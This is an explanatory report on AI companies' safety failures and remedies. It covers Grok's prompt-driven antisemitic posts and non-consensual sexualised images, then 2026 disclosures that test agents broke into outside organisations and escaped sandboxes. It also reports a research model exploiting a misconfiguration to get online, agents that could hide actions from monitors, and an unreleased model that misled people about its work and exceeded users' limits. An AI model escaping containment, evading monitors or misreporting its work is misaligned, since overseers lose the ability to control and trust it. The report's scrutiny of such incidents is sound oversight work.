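On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had announced a few days earlier that xAI had improved Grok, and xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on 8 July and deleted some of the posts. Nolan quotes xAI's later apology for "the horrific behavior many experienced".

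In its full explanation, xAI said that an update to code outside the model had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and these had made Grok echo extreme posts by X users. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

Grok 4, released the next day, had related faults. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. When asked for an opinion, it looked up what Musk had said, to agree with its maker. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account of both problems and the sentences xAI added to the prompt in response. xAI instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier Groks, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It later added "even when asked"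 to the second instruction.

These repairs were narrow, each dealing with a question that users had already asked. In its August model card, xAI described the prompt as its primary safeguard against deception and bias, although the prompt had already gone wrong in February, May and July.

The prompts published as part of the May remedies let outsiders see within hours that a line had changed. But the remedies did not prevent the July failure, because review guards against an employee acting alone and this change came from the company's own update.

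The posts did xAI little visible harm. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 X added a button that let users alter pictures on the site with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some of the pictures showed children. The altered pictures appeared publicly, often in replies to the person whose photograph had been used.

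In May xAI had explained a fault in its own systems, but it put most of the responsibility for the images on users. X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 14 January Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixed the bug if someone manipulated Grok into doing something unexpected. By then several news reports had quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", but Grok's own account had posted it in reply to a user. A chatbot will produce an apology on request, so the post was not evidence of what xAI had found.

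X limited Grok's image feature twice. On 9 January it restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but didn't stop them, and free users could still make images in Grok's separate app. On 14 January X said it had introduced technical blocks to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would prevent users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

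The best-known estimate of the scale came eight days later from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. They classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised and extrapolated to roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. They estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

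Because the sample is so large, chance could shift the main figure by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 sampled images, and chance alone could shift it by a fifth.

The definition matters much more than the sampling, because the researchers counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, along with more explicit ones. They did not examine the users' requests, so they could not tell how many of the people had consented, or how many of the original photographs were already revealing. The figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of victims. The group is also a longtime opponent of X, which sued it in 2023 and lost in the trial court. A separate count by *The New York Times* over nine days, limited to sexualised images of women, found at least 1.8 million. Even by this narrower estimate,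 the abuse was on a scale that X could not have overlooked.

Grok still produced sexualised images after the January measures. When Reuters reporters tested it in private conversations later that month, it complied with most of their requests to sexualise their photographs, even when they said that the person had not consented. The public account had become more restrictive, which suggests that X had fixed the publicly visible part of the problem. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing moderation in a product whose app was rated for ages 13 and over, though some of its tests may have been run before the January measures.

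### The same fault and the same cause

The images are the clearest case of the same fault recurring. In May 2025, seven months before the scandal, Çelebi mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photographs when users asked. xAI therefore had public notice of the problem well before X added the button that made the feature available to everyone on the site. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, from August 2025, lists child sexual abuse material among prohibited requests, but not sexual images of adults made without their consent.

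The political failures, a remark about South Africa and later praise for Hitler, were less alike in content but had much the same cause. In both cases xAI lost control of the instructions that Grok received, and its remedy for the first failure was too narrow to prevent the second. The July posts meet the definition of recurrence even though their content was new.

This cause appears to have become more dangerous. xAI reported in the card for Grok 4.20 that the model follows its system prompt more closely than its predecessors did. As a side effect, it went along with misuse in 32% of audit tests in which the prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Closer obedience makes a good prompt a better safeguard, but would increase the harm from a mistaken or unauthorised one. Grok's political failures also continued after July 2025. That November, it claimed in French on X that the Nazis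 built the gas chambers at Auschwitz for disinfection, a standard argument of Holocaust deniers. French prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. xAI does not appear to have publicly explained the cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether its controls over prompt changes had failed again.

The July and December failures probably both resulted from too little testing before release. Asking a new chatbot its name and its opinions takes minutes, and xAI either did not do so or did not act on the answers. The obvious misuse of the image button was one that journalists had already described. xAI may have tested both products and misjudged the results, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Unlike OpenAI, xAI did not publish an account of what its tests had missed.

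The scope of xAI's safety documents helps explain how they could improve while the company's conduct got worse. Rival researchers and watchdog groups had asked for a framework and model cards, and xAI supplied them. Its frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, as the Seoul commitments intended, so a company can follow such a framework fully while its chatbot digitally undresses strangers in images. Most of the refusal tests in its model cards use text. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests, including requests for child sexual abuse material. That result did not cover xAI's separate image generator, for which the company never published any tests.

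xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and its newer documents sometimes use the name SpaceXAI. Before SpaceX's planned share listing, several nonprofit groups, including The Midas Project, wrote a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, WIRED reported. One of the letter's authors was Guidelight AI Standards, which the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler helped to found. Investors can make a bad reputation expensive in a way that rival researchers cannot, although a rocket business worth more than $1 trillion may hide the cost. Lawsuits by US states are the latest outside pressure, and they will make it harder to tell whether any later improvement in Grok came from critics, shareholders or the courts.

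## Training pauses and cancelled releases after the 2026 agent break-ins

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training runs, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. These steps went further than publishing documents late or rewriting rules.

The pauses and cancellations followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In mid-2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Such tests are meant to run in isolation, so the break-ins showed that the developers were not testing dangerous models the way they intended.

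### Four disclosures

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intruder in its systems in July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company, and blamed a faulty set-up during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

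Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. Companies do not usually search 141,000 old test runs unprompted, so OpenAI's disclosure probably led to the search.

Google disclosed its cases four months after they happened, and only after an enquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. It is unclear whether Google already knew about them or found them because of the enquiry, but the press prompted the disclosure in either case. Press attention had a similar effect in 2025, when Google named its outside testers to *TIME* after months of silence. The episode does not seem to have slowed Google's products, since it announced Gemini 4 Argon twelve days later.

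OpenAI kept finding older cases involving its own models. In June an experimental model had entered a non-public part of an Australian government statistics site connected with Medicare, the public health scheme. ynet's *ההשקה בוטלה*, an Israeli report, says OpenAI spotted this in mid-August but did not tell the authorities until 10 September, and later admitted it should have told them sooner. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number partly reflects how widely OpenAI searched, so it does not show that OpenAI's agents behaved worse than its rivals'.

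### OpenAI stops training twice

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some of the work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced a wider pause, which ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked to the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

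OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the July attack, but that it had still delayed some of the model's development to strengthen and test the protections around it. According to Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026), the company also said that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack if they had been active. This claim is based on OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and it implies that agents in the company's internal tests ran without protections it already had.

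On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training, testing and use of outside tools for its most capable models. It then set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

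### Did the August remedy fail?

In September, an OpenAI agent again reached the internet from an environment that should have kept it in, a little over two months after the July attack and about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The August remedy had therefore failed to prevent escapes. OpenAI's own exercise afterwards is stronger evidence of this than the incident, because it found further ways out that the August work had left open.

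The case that OpenAI caught the problem sooner is stronger. OpenAI took about two months to spot the June intrusion in Australia, and in July Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. In September OpenAI itself caught the agent and began the pause the same day. The harm was also smaller, because the agent had contacted a chatbot rather than broken into a company, but one mild case might only mean that OpenAI was lucky.

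However, quick detection depends on monitoring. On 22 October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, so OpenAI may have missed some escapes while that weakness existed. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the groups had not verified the repairs.

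In its summary, OpenAI said its tests had found no way to get online that agents "could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This wording does not rule out a route that takes some effort.

The August remedy probably improved OpenAI's detection much more than its containment. The September remedy was broader, because it covered testing and internal use as well as training, and OpenAI attacked its own defences before it restarted. None of the later reports on its training mentions an escape after 1 October, but two months is a short time, and OpenAI did not report a June escape until 10 September.

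### A model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at its tasks, but she criticized how it reported its work and its failure to stay within users' limits. In OpenAI's tests, the model tended to mislead people about what it had done. ynet contrasts an assistant that admits it could not get some information with one that looks for another way to access it without asking permission. OpenAI did not say whether or when it would release a corrected version.

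The break-ins had shown agents going beyond their permission, and OpenAI refused to sell a new model that had the same tendency. Of the remedies, this one does the most to prevent the same problem in the next product. It was also a real sacrifice, although GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market in the meantime.

A less flattering explanation is that an assistant is a poor product if it exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Business customers would have found the fault quickly, and OpenAI already had a model to sell them. Safety and commercial reasons both favored the decision, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

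### Anthropic's two essays

Anthropic first responded by suspending certain hacking tests of unreleased models and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning. In October it gave more detail in its stock market listing filing, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises. Four models had got out of their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One of them reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or worked together.

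Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had meanwhile argued for slowing the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he called for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars within 6 to 12 months. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

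His plan had three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments;
- those governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

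Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second and third depended on other parties. For that reason, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. In February, Anthropic had already dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

But in the same filing, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining its next major model for more than a month. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. On 30 November Amodei presented the delay publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and KTVU reports that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

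Anthropic was already moving dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to security, alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) and monitoring. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reported that the company had also paused the general release of some new models.

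Only part of this deals with the lapse. NDTV reported that the filing gave the theft of model weights and other intellectual property as the reason for the delay. Better security for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, protects them from thieves, but the break-ins involved models getting out. In the essay, Amodei added a second purpose, improving the quality of the model's alignment, which is much closer to what went wrong in the tests. The restricted clusters might help with both problems.

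Amodei also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a bar on training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. The wait does not apply to safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

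### What the pauses cost and who can check them

| Remedy | How long | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Only OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Until 28 August | Only OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI's pause of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Little, as OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later |
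| OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | A statement to investors, but neither date |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes the strongest case against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be ready to use its computers for the later stages anyway, in which case the pause would be part of the normal cycle.

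Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because inventing a delay in a share prospectus would be legally risky. Another commenter thought staff would expose a fake pause. This is plausible, since more than 100 people have changed jobs because of the company's new priorities and would notice if the work were fake.

The embedded evaluators could eventually settle such questions, because they would see when a training run starts. So far their access is limited. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI signed agreements with four research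 organisations in November, which may help with its later pauses but came too late for outsiders to watch the first two.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would still bring about 1.8 times the progress of a year at the old speed. Progress will not stop, because the delay affects only the start of one model's training and other research will continue.

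The delay has not interrupted current sales either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, although some funds had to buy them that day because an index provider was adding the stock. Investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a serious loss. Any harm to Anthropic would come in 2027, when a rival may have the better model.

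These remedies were more expensive than almost any other response to criticism of an AI company, but they are temporary by design. The work the companies did during the pauses, such as OpenAI's network restrictions or Anthropic's secure clusters, could last, but all of it was less than a year old at the end of November.

### What prompted the pauses

The companies faced pressure from several directions, but some of it came too late to have caused OpenAI's pause, which was announced on 18 August. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, though OpenAI may have known that the report was coming, and Senator Hawley's inquiry into the breach came in September. The victim already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, and both its own alarm and the expected publicity gave it reason to act.

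It is even harder to credit critics with the September pause. OpenAI stopped its most capable models on the day the agent got out, before outsiders could criticize the escape. But by then the company had spent two months explaining the first escape, and a second one that came out later would have been much worse for it. Criticism of the July attack may well have made OpenAI quicker to stop in September. That would be an unusual form of specific deterrence, because the criticism would have changed how the company responded to the second escape without preventing it.

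OpenAI was under pressure from several sides when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It was apologising to Australia, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and some of its own researchers, including the three it parted with in October, were publicly urging caution. Jain gave only the model's test results as the reason. They may be the whole explanation, but outsiders cannot tell, because the pressure may have determined how good the results had to be.

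Amodei stressed in November that Anthropic's delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company had acted "proactively". In September, though, he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that convinced him to slow down, and had written that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it. The statements are compatible if he meant in November that no new incident at Anthropic had triggered this delay. But a reader who saw only the November essay would underestimate how much the summer's break-ins had shaped the company's policy.

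Anthropic's earlier conduct gives his account some support, because the company had already delayed a model without a scandal. It held back Mythos from February to June 2026, before any company had disclosed a break-in, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. Anthropic also told investors about the new delay five weeks before the essay, so the praise and headlines of 30 November cannot have prompted it, although a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to look careful.

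Amodei gives a different account of how reputation affects AI companies. He asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those firms almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He is praising his own strategy, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, OpenAI soon copied Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. Nobody had criticised OpenAI for lacking them, but its agents' break-ins were still in the news.

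## How long published safety commitments last

One company's record is usually too short to show whether criticism had a lasting effect. Public scorecards provide more evidence because researchers grade many companies at once and grade most of them again about a year later. A company that did badly can therefore expect to be graded again. If that pressure permanently changes how companies behave, their grades should rise and stay higher.

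The scorecards are imperfect because researchers change the questions between editions and a company can gain points by filling in a questionnaire more fully without changing anything else.

### A transparency index that rose and fell

The longest-running annual scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that companies build products on. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and who tested the model before release. Two people score each answer separately, and the company can then contest its score or disclose more.

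| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that public scoring can get companies to disclose more. The researchers kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. In these reports, companies published previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 questions each (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The cause is easier to identify here than with Google's model cards, because the companies wrote these reports for the index.

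Much of the gain did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last.

The questions had also changed, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 9 were unchanged, 55 were new, and 36 were reworded, split or merged from earlier ones. The researchers deliberately made several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years would probably have lost points.

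The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The researchers gathered public information on six others, including xAI, which they scored for the first time. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 points each. Without those two scores, the average would still have fallen to about 46.

Harder questions don't explain the whole 17-point fall either. Amazon and Meta both submitted reports in 2025 and faced the same new questions, but Amazon lost 2 points while Meta lost 29. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was still far above its 2023 level. The 17-point fall therefore overstates the industry's loss of openness, but for Meta at least the loss was probably real.

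Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the table. These five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, reputational pressure sets a minimum score for companies that care about their reputations, and xAI's score suggests that some do not.

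### Scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues did a single round of scoring for the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two members of the team also worked on the transparency index, which used similar methods, so the two studies are not fully independent.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten averaged 41%. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%.

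The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, for which eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average for this promise as 17% and its main text gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but many companies earned those points automatically because they make no images or audio. The eight that do averaged 84%.

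A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Companies have good reason to say little about weight security, and only one of the eight commitments requires publication. The scorers also had to interpret vague promises, and they initially agreed on 76% of their scores, compared with 89% for the 2025 transparency index.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum and among the companies that critics watch most closely. This is consistent with scrutiny improving conduct, but these companies also have the most staff to write documents. The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether any company changed its conduct because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to answer that question.

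In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made another set of voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee this, hire an outside assessor and report the findings to a board committee. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, these promises do not appear to go much further than existing ones. Unless the companies publish the findings, researchers will find it hard to repeat the earlier study on the new promises.

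### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety four times since November 2024. The grades below are from three of those assessments. The first column comes from an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and the other two come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

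| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The grades followed a similar pattern to the transparency scores. At least four of the six original companies improved in the first year. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved, and four got worse.

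Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the results. In July 2026 they considered 37 topics, 35 of them from the previous edition, so grades from the two editions can be compared much more reliably than the transparency scores. The two new topics, serious incidents and military use, may have lowered some grades.

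Small score differences can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 was just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. The experts choose how much weight to give each topic, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a grade change is due to the company and how much to the graders. The evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026, before the agent break-ins became public.

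Some criticism had no visible effect. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Seven months later, all three received an F in that area, and no company scored above a D+.

In their most serious finding, the reviewers wrote in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. They called this "moving goalposts" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

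The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner. It announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026 and says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios noted that several panel members have strong concerns about advanced AI. It also reported that Mistral, which releases models that customers can download and adapt, objected that the grading penalises companies for leaving safety controls to those customers.

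This bias probably makes every grade harsher, but it is less likely to explain why some companies' grades rose and others fell, since the same institute ran each edition. Readers can also check the finding about pause pledges against the companies' own documents.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he noted that more than half now answer it, after showing little or no interest at first. The number of companies submitting reports to the transparency index had meanwhile halved, so participation in scorecards is not rising generally.

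### Counting unannounced changes

Two versions of a safety framework can differ in dozens of places, and most readers rely on the developer's summary of what changed. Zhu measured how much those summaries leave out. The September 2026 study covers 43 versions of the frameworks published by the twelve developers that did so after the Seoul summit. Seven of the developers had issued at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

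Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer must disclose or what follows from a bad result. Rewording with the same force did not count. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account mentioned the right subject but not what had happened, and silent otherwise.

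The study's main measure, the silent revision rate, has a strict and a loose form:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- loose rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework contained 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 86% (18 of 21), and the loose rate, which does not, is 62% (13 of 21). One partly announced change reduced how often Microsoft would discuss improving the framework, from every six months to every twelve. Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which is true but does not reveal that the discussions would become less frequent.

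Developers published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve pairs. xAI published none for its four revisions, so it has no rate. In the other eight, 252 of 392 material changes were silent or only partly announced, a strict rate of 64%. The loose rate was 30%, because it leaves out the roughly one-third of changes for which the developer directed readers to the right subject without fully announcing the change.

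Google DeepMind originally defined one danger level by AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI weakened a commitment to give outside researchers and governments access to its models and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. The list also omitted a looser rule on fine-tuned models, which Steven Adler, a former employee, found himself and complained about in April 2025.

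Developers occasionally change a framework without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework but kept the old version number. The new file narrowed the scope from models that match or exceed the best in existence to only those that exceed them.

### How many commitments survived

The developers materially changed 306 of the older commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table shows seven of the revisions, and its last column gives the strict rate.

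| Revision | Months since previous version | Commitments in previous version | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 13 | 73 | 47 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 16 | 41 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 8 | 33 | 17 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 12 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 9 | 69 | 56 | 26 | 67% |
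| Meta, April 2026 | 14 | 49 | 11 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 7 | 39 | 6 | 11 | 48% |

The 75% excludes commitments that did not change. Across all twelve pairs, revisions left about 43% of older commitments unchanged, strengthened 14%, and weakened, removed or moved the other 43%. Many commitments therefore lasted less than a year and a half. The share weakened ranged from 15% in Google DeepMind's latest revision to 81% in Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

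The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, just under half of all material changes weakened a framework, though new commitments may be worth less than the ones they replace. In April 2026, Meta weakened 11 commitments and added 57. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the greater detail in Meta's framework and raised the company's grade.

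Developers announced weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings lacked a full announcement, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the loose count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore omitted the two kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide anything. The people who write the summary may be proudest of what they added.

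### How far to trust the count

Zhu designed the study, wrote the rules for classifying changes, expected a particular result and settled the disputed cases. No other human coded the commitments. Claude models made the first pass through all 710, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45. Later checks also used Claude models. Agreement among the models shows that the rules are consistent, but not that a human expert would reach the same verdicts. Anthropic makes Claude, so its models also helped classify its own policy and those of its rivals.

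The line between announced and partly announced was hard to draw. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with the study's verdicts on this question was about 0.6 on a standard scale, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the loose rate also fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, but it drops to 49% when the unit is a section of a document instead of a single commitment.

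The rates also leave out the best practice in the industry, which is Anthropic's publication of a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its eight revisions. Zhu counts those revisions as fully disclosed. No similar study covers rulebooks in other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. But the finding that companies loosened many commitments does not depend on how the announcements were coded, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

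### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic openly announced the best-known weakening of a published safety commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause scaling its models, delay releasing them, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances if Anthropic could not secure them.

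In passages Zhu quotes, Anthropic wrote that it was "choosing to acknowledge these challenges transparently" and restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. It wanted promises it could keep on its own, which it called "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". The new policy separated these from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

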